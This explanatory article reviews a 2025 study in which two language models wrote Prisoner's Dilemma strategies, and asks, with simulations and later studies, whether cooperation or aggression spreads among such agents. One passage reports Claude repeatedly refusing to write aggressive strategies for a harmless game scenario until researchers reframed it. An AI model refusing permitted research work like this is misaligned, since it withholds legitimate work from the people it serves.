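# Cooperation and aggression in Prisoner's Dilemma strategies written by language models: the study by Willis et al. (2025)

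## How the study worked

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player scores higher by acting selfishly, although both would score higher if neither did. Economists, biologists and political scientists have long used its repeated form, the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, to study how cooperation arises and breaks down. In January 2025, Richard Willis, Yali Du, Joel Leibo and Michael Luck used it to study large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They had two models write strategies for the game, then simulated populations in which higher-scoring dispositions spread, to see whether cooperation or aggression would prevail. The models wrote aggressive strategies because a third of the prompts asked for them. These strategies were at a disadvantage in most conditions, but they could persist when they began as the majority or when random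 errors changed some moves.

The experiment grew out of a worry about software agents that interact with one another while acting for their users. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, a three-page conference version of the study, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) point out that competent agents can produce a poor collective outcome even when each one behaves rationally. If aggressive agents do well, competition may make the whole system more aggressive.

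### The game

In each round both players choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. The study used the standard payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 for each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore earns more whatever the other player does, but if both players defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If they took turns exploiting each other, they would average 2.5 each, which is still less than they would get by both cooperating.

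Repeating the game makes cooperation possible because a player's move can change how the opponent behaves later. The best-known strategy that uses this is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. In a match of 1,000 rounds, the length used in the study, two Tit-for-Tat players cooperate throughout and earn 3,000 points each. A player who always defects against Tit-for-Tat earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 999, for a total of 1,004 against Tit-for-Tat's 999. The defector wins the match but earns about a third of what each player earns when two Tit-for-Tat players meet. In the study's simulations, players spread according to their scores, whether or not they beat their opponents, so an aggressive strategy can win its matches and still die out.

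Willis et al. also ran the game with noise, giving each player's chosen move a 10% chance of flipping to the opposite one in every round. At least one of the two moves therefore flips in 19% of rounds. Noise lowers the scores of strictly reciprocal strategies such as Tit-for-Tat. If one of two Tit-for-Tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection, the first copies it back, and they take turns defecting until another accident leads to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Over a long noisy match, the four possible combinations of moves occur about equally often, which lowers the pair's average from 3 points a round to 2.25.

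### Why whole strategies

Researchers who test language models on games usually have the model choose one move at a time, and models of the early 2020s were bad at this. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round series of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that followed simple rules. GPT-4 needed about three rounds to work out an opponent that never changed its move, and it improved against opponents that cycled through the moves in a fixed order. But when the opponent copied the model's previous move, or played the move that would have beaten it, GPT-4 had at best a slight edge and the models as a group did poorly. Tit-for-Tat also copies the other side's last move, so a player that cannot recognise this pattern has little chance of playing the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma sensibly.

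Willis and his colleagues had the models write a strategy, meaning a complete rule that gives the next move for any history of play. This lets a model plan for patterns in advance instead of spotting them during a match, and they report that many of the strategies contained sub-functions for detecting simple patterns up to a fixed length. A user can also read and test a written strategy before deciding whether to use it.

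Cost is a further reason, as Willis, Zhao and colleagues stress in their 2026 follow-up to the study, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. A strategy needs a few calls to the model when it is written and none during play. The 75 strategies in one of the 2025 tournaments form 2,775 different pairs, and at 1,000 rounds a match and 20 repetitions those pairs make 111 million moves. Asking a model for each move would have been far too expensive. However, the results describe what a model writes when it plans ahead, which may differ from what the same model would do if it chose each move during play.

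### From prompt to program

The two models were OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both frontier systems at the time. Each prompt specified an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude for the strategy. The researchers also varied how they asked for the strategies.

With the Default prompt, the model received a description of the game in game-theoretic language and wrote a strategy in plain English that fitted the attitude. The Refine prompt added a step in which the model listed criticisms of its own strategy and rewrote it to meet them. The Prose prompt first gave the model one of four real-world scenarios with the same incentive structure, such as a diplomatic negotiation over trade protocols, without mentioning the game. The model wrote a high-level strategy for the scenario, then translated it into moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Comparing Prose with Default gives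 some indication of how much a model's behaviour depends on the vocabulary of game theory.

Requests like this can be very simple. In the 2026 follow-up, which used other games and attitudes, Willis and colleagues told each model to "Design a … strategy for this game", with a word such as "selfish" or "altruistic" in the gap, and to specify exactly when to cooperate and when to defect. The model had to decide what selfishness or altruism meant in the game, and that interpretation is much of what these experiments measure.

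Willis et al. collected 25 strategies for every combination of model, attitude and prompt style, or 75 for each model and style across the three attitudes. ChatGPT-4o then converted all the descriptions, including Claude's, into Python functions. The researchers repaired faulty code by hand or replaced the strategy.

Each set of 75 strategies went into a tournament in which every strategy met every other, and the authors repeated the tournament 20 times. For each pair of attitudes, such as aggressive and neutral, they averaged the points per round over all matches to get each attitude's typical payoff against the other. To check quality, they also entered strategies in a separate tournament with 11 well-known algorithms written by people, including Tit-for-Tat and a player that moves at random.

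### Evolution in a population of twelve

A tournament measures how well the attitudes do when all are present in fixed numbers. To find out which would spread, Willis et al. built populations of attitude-agents, simulated players that each have a fixed attitude but no fixed strategy. Before each match, an agent draws a strategy at random from the 25 that the model wrote for its attitude. The simulation therefore tracks the spread of attitudes, not individual strategies. One very successful aggressive strategy cannot take over by itself, because the agents that use it in one match will probably use one of the other 24 in the next. This resembles a world in which people see how well their neighbours' assistants are doing and copy the general instruction, "be aggressive" or "be cooperative", without seeing the code.

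The populations changed through a Moran process, a model that the statistician Patrick Moran introduced in 1958 for genetics. The study used the Python library Axelrod, whose documentation page *Moran Process* describes the procedure. Every pair of players meets, and the program adds up each player's scores. It then picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to that player's score, and one player to remove, with all players equally likely to be picked. The copy replaces the removed player, and the cycle repeats.

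For example, if three players of different types, X, Y and Z, have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, their chances of being copied are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, because the payoffs add up to 6. Each player has a 1/3 chance of being removed.

| Player | Payoff | Chance of copying | Chance of removal | Chance that its type grows to two players | Chance that its type disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
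| Y | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Z | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 5/18 |

X's type grows if the process copies X (1/2) and removes one of the other two (2/3), which has a probability of 1/3. It disappears if the process removes X (1/3) and copies another player (1/2), which has a probability of 1/6. X's type is therefore twice as likely to grow as to disappear. Y earns exactly the average, so its type is equally likely to do either. Z's type will probably disappear eventually, but it has a 1/9 chance of doubling its numbers at this step, and such chance events can determine the outcome in a small population. One time in three, the process copies and removes the same player, and nothing changes.

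Each population had 12 players. It started either balanced, with four players of each attitude, or tilted towards aggression, with eight aggressive players and two of each other attitude. There was no mutation, so an attitude that had disappeared could not return, and every run ended with all 12 players sharing one attitude. The authors call this an aggressive equilibrium when all the players are aggressive. They did 100 runs for each combination of model, prompt style, starting population and noise setting, 2,400 in all, and counted how many runs ended with each attitude.

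### What counts as an advantage

If 50 of 100 runs from the tilted start ended in an aggressive equilibrium, that would be a poor result for aggression, even though half sounds like a lot.

Without mutation, everyone in the final population descends from one of the 12 founders. If payoffs made no difference, each founder would have a 1/12 chance of being that ancestor, so an attitude would win a third of the time if it started with four players and two thirds of the time if it started with eight. The starting share is therefore the benchmark. Winning more often than that suggests an advantage, and less often a disadvantage. Fifty aggressive endings in 100 are well below the 67 expected by chance when eight founders are aggressive.

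A formula in the textbook chapter *Moran Process* shows how far payoffs can move the odds. If one type always earns r times as much as the rest, and starts with i players out of N, its chance of taking over is

(1 − r⁻ⁱ) / (1 − r⁻ᴺ)

With 12 players this gives:

| Payoff relative to the others (r) | Chance of takeover from 4 players | Chance of takeover from 8 players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | 37% |
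| 0.9 | 21% | 52% |
| 1.0 (no difference) | 33% | 67% |
| 1.1 | 47% | 78% |

An attitude that earns a fifth less than its rivals will still take over more than a third of the time if it starts with eight players. Comparing that rate with zero would make the attitude look alarmingly successful despite its clear disadvantage.

The table is a simplification, because in the study an attitude's payoff depended on who else was in the population. Aggressive players earn more among cooperators than among other aggressive players, so their chance of spreading changes with the mix. *Moran Process* works through a small example in which a newcomer in a group of four earns more as its own type becomes more common. Its chance of taking over is 2/9, or 22%, slightly below the benchmark of 1/4, or 25%. The benchmark is the same for any game because it is the chance of taking over when payoffs have no effect.

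### Limits of the design

With 100 runs, the percentages vary by chance. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), who repeated the experiment with newer models, estimates the original study's sampling error at about 5 percentage points. From a balanced start, an aggressive share between roughly 24% and 43% is therefore compatible with no advantage either way. A gap between two conditions needs to be at least about 13 points to be distinguished reliably from chance, and several gaps in the study are smaller.

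More runs would shrink this error, but not the uncertainty that comes from having only one set of 25 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and prompt. Sending the same prompts again would have produced 25 other strategies, perhaps with a different average payoff, and the design provides no way to estimate the difference. Zúñiga Bolívar accepts the same limitation in the later experiment and draws conclusions only about the strategies actually written.

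The conversion to code could also affect the results. In a similar experiment, reported in *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had a second model convert a tenth of the strategies again. The aggressive share of outcomes changed by at most 4 points, but the leading attitude switched between cooperative and neutral in five of twelve cases, all of them close. Small differences between those two attitudes therefore deserve little weight. *Not a Monolith* mistakenly describes the 2025 study as letting each company's model convert its own strategies. ChatGPT-4o did all the converting, so a difference between the two models' results cannot come from Claude being a better or worse programmer, though ChatGPT-4o may have converted its own prose more faithfully than Claude's.

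The experimenters assigned the attitudes, which is the most important limitation for anyone asking whether language models tend towards aggression. They made a third of the strategies aggressive and set how many aggressive players each population started with. The experiment can therefore measure how well a model's aggressive strategies do against its cooperative and neutral ones, but not how often a model would choose aggression without being asked. The neutral prompts come closest to testing the latter.

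## The case that cooperation has the advantage

In the full paper on the study, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) concluded that aggressive strategies "tend to be disadvantaged" in most scenarios. The results without noise support this best. For both models and all three prompt styles, aggressive strategies earned less than the others when the three attitudes were equally common, and they took over fewer populations than they would have by chance.

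### What the models wrote

The authors first checked that the strategies fitted their attitudes. Under the Default prompt, the strategies cooperated in the following shares of rounds:

| Strategies | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, aggressive | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| ChatGPT-4o, cooperative | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| ChatGPT-4o, neutral | 42% | 99% | 99% |
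| Claude, aggressive | 21% | 15% | 18% |
| Claude, cooperative | 16% | 99% | 98% |
| Claude, neutral | 17% | 99% | 99% |

Cooperative and neutral strategies tended to open with cooperation and then play roughly like Tit-for-Tat, so they almost always cooperated with each other. Aggressive strategies typically opened with defection, and their opponents retaliated. Claude's cooperative strategies cooperated in 99% of rounds with each other but only 16% against aggressive ones. Aggressive strategies would have scored much higher against opponents that always cooperated.

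The two models wrote different kinds of aggressive strategies. ChatGPT-4o's exploited neutral opponents to some extent, cooperating in only 28% of rounds while those opponents cooperated in 42%. Claude's aggressive strategies defected more, but their opponents defected just as often. Claude's strategies also frequently compared their own running score with the opponent's, which ChatGPT-4o's did not. Some of Claude's aggressive strategies offered cooperation after several rounds of mutual defection, which helps explain why Claude's aggressive strategies cooperated most with one another.

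Claude frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy for an early version of the Prose prompt, in which academic researchers could share their findings with a colleague or hide them. The authors moved the scenario to commercial engineering, which solved the problem. The incentives were similar in both versions, so the refusals seem to have depended on the social setting. The final experiment used only the engineering version, so its results do not reflect this reluctance.

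Neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like cooperative ones. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either had trouble telling the two attitudes apart in this game or leaned towards cooperation even when prompted to be neutral. They suspect that such a lean comes from fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers adjust a model to fit human values. In the shorter conference version, they mention only the lean. The study cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict the same strategies. A model may also have taken "neutral" to mean "play well", and much of the published research on the game favours cooperative strategies like Tit-for-Tat. This is plausible because Willis and colleagues observed that both models applied game theory even to the Prose scenarios.

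Later work on other models suggests that the words used for the moves may also affect cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, studied the choices and internal activity of four open models. The three larger models cooperated in every round with copies of themselves when the prompt called the moves Cooperate and Defect and asked for an immediate answer. With neutral labels, none of the four cooperated consistently. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, usually defected, but its later layers pushed strongly towards cooperation before the final layer reversed the push. This internal push also depended on the words Cooperate and Defect. All four models had already been fine-tuned, so the experiments do not show whether fine-tuning created the tendency to cooperate.

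The names of the moves might therefore explain some of the cooperation in the 2025 study, but probably not all of it. The Prose prompt began with a scenario that avoided the game's vocabulary, and ChatGPT-4o's neutral Prose strategies still earned 2.93 points a round against each other, close to the 3 points of full cooperation. However, the models were given a description of the game when they translated their Prose strategies into moves.

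### Why aggression earns less

The next table shows the average points per round that each attitude (row) earned against each opponent (column), without noise.

| Prompt and attitude | ChatGPT-4o: against aggressive | against cooperative | against neutral | Claude: against aggressive | against cooperative | against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
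| Default, cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.41 | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| Default, neutral | 1.55 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.47 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Refine, aggressive | 2.20 | 2.57 | 2.63 | 1.87 | 2.18 | 2.04 |
| Refine, cooperative | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.10 | 2.86 | 2.67 |
| Refine, neutral | 2.55 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.01 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| Prose, aggressive | 1.65 | 2.29 | 2.35 | 1.64 | 2.24 | 2.19 |
| Prose, cooperative | 2.08 | 2.82 | 2.89 | 2.02 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
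| Prose, neutral | 2.12 | 2.89 | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.64 | 2.63 |

When one of ChatGPT-4o's aggressive Default strategies played a cooperative one, it won the match with 2.09 points a round to its opponent's 1.55. Two cooperative strategies playing each other would have earned 3.00 each.

The cooperation rates show where the missing points went. Together with the payoffs, they imply that the aggressive player exploited its opponent in about a quarter of the rounds. In about an eighth the opponent exploited the aggressive player, in another eighth both cooperated, and in the remaining half both defected. The aggressive player's average was therefore about

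(1/4 × 5) + (1/8 × 0) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/2 × 1) ≈ 2.1

The 5-point rounds were too rare to make up for all the 1-point rounds. On average, the aggressive player scored 0.91 points a round less than it would have under mutual cooperation, and its opponent scored 1.45 less.

Claude's aggressive Default strategies did not win their matches by a meaningful margin. They scored 1.42 points against cooperative opponents, who scored 1.41, and lost slightly to neutral ones, 1.44 to 1.47. Both players defected in about three quarters of the rounds between aggressive and cooperative strategies. With the Refine and Prose prompts, Claude's aggressive strategies outscored their cooperative and neutral opponents by 0.03 to 0.22 points. Willis and colleagues conclude that Claude was less adept than ChatGPT-4o at writing effective aggressive strategies, although Claude's aggressive Default strategies defected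 more than ChatGPT-4o's.

One attitude dominates another, in the game-theory sense, if it earns more against every kind of opponent, which here means in every column of the table. Under Refine and Prose, the cooperative and neutral attitudes both dominate the aggressive one for both models. With Claude's Prose strategies, for example, a cooperative player earns 2.02, 2.64 and 2.65 against the three kinds of opponent, while an aggressive player earns 1.64, 2.24 and 2.19. A user who wanted only a high score would have no reason to ask for aggression, whatever other users asked for.

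Cooperation does not dominate under the Default prompt because aggression is the better reply to an aggressive opponent. This matters mainly when most players start out aggressive, since aggression is a much worse reply to the other two attitudes. Dominance also describes averages over 25 strategies, and individual strategies with the same attitude varied considerably in quality.

In all these matches, the opponents came from the same model and prompt style. The tournament with 11 human-written algorithms, which the authors repeated 200 times, tested the strategies against more varied opponents. The cooperative and neutral attitudes did well and the aggressive one did poorly, although self-criticism later improved ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies. The authors caution that aggression might do better against different opponents. The tournament included Tit-for-Tat, which punishes defection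 at once, and an aggressive strategy would do better in a field with more players that never retaliate.

### Populations with four players of each attitude

In the evolutionary simulations that started with four players of each attitude, each player at first meets three others of its own kind and four of each other kind. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive Default players should then earn about 2.08 points a round on average, and the others about 2.47, which gives a ratio of 0.84. If this ratio stayed fixed, the takeover formula from the previous section would give aggression a 14% chance. The simulations also gave 14%. The same calculation works well for the other five sets of strategies:

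| Strategies | Aggressive payoff relative to the others | Aggressive takeovers predicted | Aggressive takeovers observed | Cooperative takeovers | Neutral takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 0.84 | 14% | 14% | 53% | 33% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 0.88 | 19% | 19% | 48% | 33% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 0.82 | 13% | 13% | 38% | 49% |
| Claude, Default | 0.61 | 2% | 4% | 49% | 47% |
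| Claude, Refine | 0.83 | 14% | 16% | 51% | 33% |
| Claude, Prose | 0.85 | 16% | 14% | 42% | 44% |

The match is partly luck, because the ratio changes during a run. Aggressive players fall further behind when they are rare and catch up when they are common. Still, the match suggests that lower payoffs account for most of aggression's poor record.

All six observed shares for aggressive players are well below their starting share of 33%. They are also below about 24%, the lowest share that chance could plausibly produce in 100 runs. Aggressive players took over in 80 of the 600 runs, compared with an expected 200. Cooperative players took over in 281 and neutral players in 239, a difference that could be due to chance.

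Neutral players behaved like cooperative ones, so this "balanced" starting population in effect had four aggressive players and eight reciprocators. That favoured cooperation, which earns the most when it has many partners. But cooperative players would still score higher in an even split. With six aggressive and six cooperative players, ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies would earn 1.96 points a round for the aggressive players and 2.21 for the cooperative ones, and Claude's would earn 1.48 and 2.13. For ChatGPT-4o, cooperation's advantage is smaller than in the study's balanced populations.

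### Strategies without an assigned attitude

These results show that cooperative strategies do well once a model has written them. The neutral strategies are only indirect evidence of whether a model would choose a cooperative strategy without being told to, because "neutral" is itself an instruction. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. Their prompt used the same payoffs as the 2025 study, but it assigned no attitude, never named the game and called the moves L and R. It told the model that its reward was its total points over several rounds.

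The researchers asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times. Together, the answers form a complete strategy for a player that remembers only the previous round. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model chose to cooperate.

| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
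|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both cooperated | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the other player defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Only the model defected | 50 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 49 |
| Both defected | 50 | 21 | 0 | 50 | 28 |

All five models usually opened with cooperation and always continued it, and four of them always punished a player who had exploited them. After mutual defection, Claude was willing to cooperate again but GPT-4o never was, so a single defection would end GPT-4o's cooperation for good. GPT-4o also wrote half of the strategies in the 2025 study, and here it chose reciprocity without being assigned an attitude.

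Pal and colleagues also checked whether an opponent could gain by not cooperating. They call a strategy a partner if it cooperates fully with a copy of itself and no opponent can earn more against it than the copy does. All five strategies were partners in an endlessly repeated game, but when the game lasted 100 rounds on average, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama still were.

Opening with cooperation also remained common when the payoffs changed greatly. In one variant, mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, mutual defection earned each 9, and defecting against a cooperator earned 19. Four of the models still cooperated in the first round at least 48 times out of 50, while Gemini did so only 5 times.

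Small changes to the instructions mattered much more. The models cooperated when the prompt didn't tell them what to aim for, but adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" cut first-round cooperation to 0 out of 50 for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, although the prompt had already said that points were the reward. GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated every time. When the added sentence told the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five almost always defected.

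In 50 trials of a one-round game, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, Gemini cooperated 8 times and Llama always cooperated. For most of these models, cooperation seems to depend on the prospect of future rounds, which fits the idea that they regard reciprocity as good play. But when the researchers had the models play each other for exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round. A purely strategic player would have defected then, because it would gain points and the opponent could no longer retaliate.

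Results are more mixed when models choose each move themselves. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that moved at random. All three tended not to defect first, although Llama 3 became exploitative unless its opponent always cooperated. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the models cooperated more than people in both settings, and Qwen cooperated in every round.

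In the largest of these comparisons, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models with neutral labels for the moves. Cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A low rate can reflect justified retaliation, since some opponents always defected, but GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time even in the first round. Across successive releases, rates fell among OpenAI's smaller models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3% to 56.8%. Affonso attributes these differences mainly to how each company trains its models. If that is right, training can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to cooperate, and the cooperativeness of ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not reliably predict how their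 successors will behave.

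## The case that aggression can take hold

Although aggressive strategies were usually at a disadvantage, Willis and colleagues ended their paper by warning that such strategies "can persist or even dominate" in some scenarios. The evidence comes from populations that began mostly aggressive, from strategies that the models had criticised and rewritten, and from games with noise.

### When aggression is the best reply

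With ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies, a player surrounded by aggression does better by joining in, earning 1.81 points a round instead of 1.55.

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a few players who try something else cannot displace it once nearly everyone uses it. The strategy must earn more against itself than the newcomers earn against it or, if those payoffs are equal, more against the newcomers than they earn against each other. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive attitude meets this condition, and in the conference version Willis and colleagues warn that aggressive equilibria could therefore be "self-sustaining".

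Cooperation passes the same test against aggression by a wider margin, 3.00 to 2.09. Which attitude has the advantage therefore depends on how common each one is. In a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, an aggressive player meets seven of its own kind and two of each other kind. It earns on average

(7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26) / 11 ≈ 1.94

A cooperative player meets eight aggressive players, one cooperative player and two neutral ones, and earns

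(8 × 1.55 + 1 × 3.00 + 2 × 2.99) / 11 ≈ 1.94

The same calculation for other populations, and for Claude's Default strategies, gives:

| Aggressive, cooperative and neutral players | ChatGPT-4o: aggressive payoff | ChatGPT-4o: cooperative payoff | Claude: aggressive payoff | Claude: cooperative payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.08 | 2.47 | 1.47 | 2.41 |
| 8, 2, 2 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.51 | 1.84 |
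| 10, 1, 1 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 1.55 |

The tilted starting population, which has eight aggressive players, happens to be at the tipping point for ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies. Cooperation earns more than aggression when there are fewer than eight aggressive players, and less when there are more. The simulations fit this. Aggression took over in 14% of the populations that started with four aggressive players, far below its starting share of 33%, and in 66% of those that started with eight, almost exactly its starting share of 67%. The three percentages published for the second result add up to 102 because of a misprint, but an error of two points would not change the interpretation.

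Claude's aggressive Default strategies are also evolutionarily stable. Against them, an aggressive player earns 1.56, a neutral one 1.47 and a cooperative one 1.41. But the aggressive strategies earn only 1.42 against cooperative opponents, compared with 2.09 for ChatGPT-4o's, so they pull ahead only when 11 of the 12 players are aggressive. With the tilted start, they began well behind and took over just 36% of populations.

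The payoffs can also predict takeover rates. The formula in the first section assumed a fixed payoff ratio, but there is a more general one for ratios that change with the population, as in the process that *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) analyses. Let gⱼ be the average payoff of the other players divided by that of the aggressive players when there are j aggressive players. The chance that aggression takes over from i players out of N is then

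(1 + g₁ + g₁g₂ + … + g₁g₂⋯gᵢ₋₁) / (1 + g₁ + g₁g₂ + … + g₁g₂⋯gₙ₋₁), where n = N

Treating cooperative and neutral players as a single type, this gives the following results for the tilted start without noise:

| Strategies | Aggressive payoff at the start | Others' payoff at the start | Aggressive takeovers calculated | Aggressive takeovers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 1.94 | 1.94 | 61% | 66% |
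| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 2.35 | 2.66 | 49% | 49% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 1.89 | 2.31 | 40% | 35% |
| Claude, Default | 1.51 | 1.86 | 36% | 36% |
| Claude, Refine | 1.96 | 2.23 | 47% | 50% |
| Claude, Prose | 1.85 | 2.18 | 44% | 41% |

Every calculated figure is within 5 points of the observed one. In five of the six sets, aggression was well below 67%, so a large majority did not protect it.

Even with ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies, evolutionary stability does little to protect an aggressive group of 12 from a cooperative newcomer. By the same formula, a single cooperative newcomer among 11 aggressive players would take over about 8% of the time, roughly the 1 in 12 expected if payoffs made no difference. An aggressive newcomer among 11 cooperative players would take over only 3.5% of the time. The study allowed no newcomers, so every aggressive equilibrium was permanent by design. If newcomers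 of both types arrived rarely and equally often, the group would spend about 70% of its time cooperating.

Willis and colleagues expected aggression to gain an advantage if non-aggressive players made up less than a third of the starting population, but they did not test this. In a group of 12 that starts with ten aggressive players, the formula gives aggression an 83% chance of taking over, the same as its starting share. Aggressive players earn more than the others at that point, but if chance reduces their numbers to seven or fewer, they fall behind by much more than they had been ahead.

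The warning is stronger for large populations, where chance matters less. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* shows that stability depends on population size multiplied by the strength of selection. With ChatGPT-4o's Default payoffs, the tipping point in a very large population is about 76% aggressive players. Above that, aggression would almost always take over, and cooperative players arriving a few at a time could not reverse it. For Claude, the tipping point is about 93%. But for a population to become that aggressive, most users would have to ask for aggression, because the models' neutral strategies behaved like cooperative ones.

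### What self-criticism changed

Willis and colleagues' other main concern was the Refine prompt, which had the models criticise and rewrite their strategies. It raised the payoffs of ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies by 0.37 to 0.48 points a round, depending on the opponent. Cooperative and neutral strategies scored as well with each other as before, so the gap between them and the aggressive strategies narrowed. Willis and colleagues call this potentially dangerous because it makes aggression more viable. Competition does less to remove aggressive strategies when users lose fewer points by choosing them.

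However, the aggressive strategies improved by cooperating more, and their opponents gained even more than they did. A cooperative player facing one of ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 1.55 points a round under Default and 2.53 under Refine. The aggressive player's lead shrank from 0.54 points to 0.04, so the unrevised strategy would have been more useful to someone who wanted to beat a rival. The two players' combined score rose from 3.64 to 5.10 points a round, out of the 6 available from mutual cooperation.

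Refine also removed the condition that made aggression self-sustaining, which was that aggression was the best reply to an aggressive opponent. Against such an opponent, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative Refine strategies earned 2.53 and its aggressive ones earned 2.20. Aggressive takeovers fell from 66% to 49% with the tilted start and rose from 14% to 19% with the balanced start, though the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

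The paper's conclusion nevertheless singles out ChatGPT-4o with self-refinement for a "significant risk" of aggressive equilibria, particularly when most players start aggressive. Without noise, the paper's results show a higher risk with Default. The statement fits the noisy games slightly better, since ChatGPT-4o's Refine strategies produced 63% aggressive takeovers when most players started aggressive, the highest figure with noise. But four of the other five sets were between 59% and 61%, and all of them were below the share of players who started aggressive.

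Claude's results support the concern more strongly. Refine raised aggressive takeovers from 4% to 16% in balanced populations and from 36% to 50% in tilted ones. Because rates near zero vary less by chance, the first increase is clearly larger than chance would produce, while the second is borderline. Takeovers rose partly because Claude's other strategies got worse. Two neutral players earned 2.98 points each under Default but 2.50 under Refine, and two cooperative players dropped from 2.99 to 2.86. The paper's summary that refinement did not significantly affect the cooperative and neutral strategies holds for ChatGPT-4o but not for Claude.

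The narrowing seems to be general. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, found it in all four newer models tested. The gap can narrow because the aggressive side exploits others better, because it cooperates more or because everyone else plays worse. These causes have very different consequences for the people whose agents are playing.

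### What noise changed

Noise did more than any prompt to help aggression. These are the average points per round when each move had a 10% chance of flipping:

| Prompt and attitude | ChatGPT-4o: against aggressive | against cooperative | against neutral | Claude: against aggressive | against cooperative | against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, aggressive | 1.52 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
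| Default, cooperative | 1.69 | 2.62 | 2.57 | 1.53 | 2.07 | 2.06 |
| Default, neutral | 1.68 | 2.60 | 2.55 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| Refine, aggressive | 2.18 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 1.95 | 2.02 | 2.11 |
| Refine, cooperative | 2.37 | 2.61 | 2.60 | 1.98 | 2.05 | 2.14 |
| Refine, neutral | 2.36 | 2.61 | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.14 | 2.24 |
| Prose, aggressive | 1.93 | 2.53 | 2.45 | 2.19 | 2.42 | 2.35 |
| Prose, cooperative | 2.09 | 2.74 | 2.67 | 2.19 | 2.51 | 2.46 |
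| Prose, neutral | 2.08 | 2.71 | 2.65 | 2.22 | 2.53 | 2.48 |

Even two players who always tried to cooperate would lose some points to this much noise, averaging 2.89, and two Tit-for-Tat players would average 2.25. ChatGPT-4o's cooperative Default strategies earned 2.62 with each other, so they recovered from accidental defections better than Tit-for-Tat does. Claude's fell from 2.99 to 2.07, below Tit-for-Tat. Willis and colleagues infer that about half of the rounds between Claude's strategies ended in mutual defection. The payoffs imply slightly less, at most about 42%, but either way a few accidental defections were enough to ruin much of the cooperation.

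Claude did far better with the Prose prompt, under which two cooperative players still earned 2.51. The authors suggest that Claude was better at recognising a possible accident when it reasoned about a real-world situation. But its three attitudes became hard to tell apart, which they take as a sign that the model had trouble understanding intentions in this setting.

With noise, the aggressive attitude earned less than the other two against every kind of opponent, except that Claude's aggressive and cooperative Prose strategies tied at 2.19 against aggressive opponents. Noise also stopped aggression from sustaining itself among ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies, because cooperative players earned 1.69 against aggressive ones, more than the 1.52 that aggressive players earned against each other.

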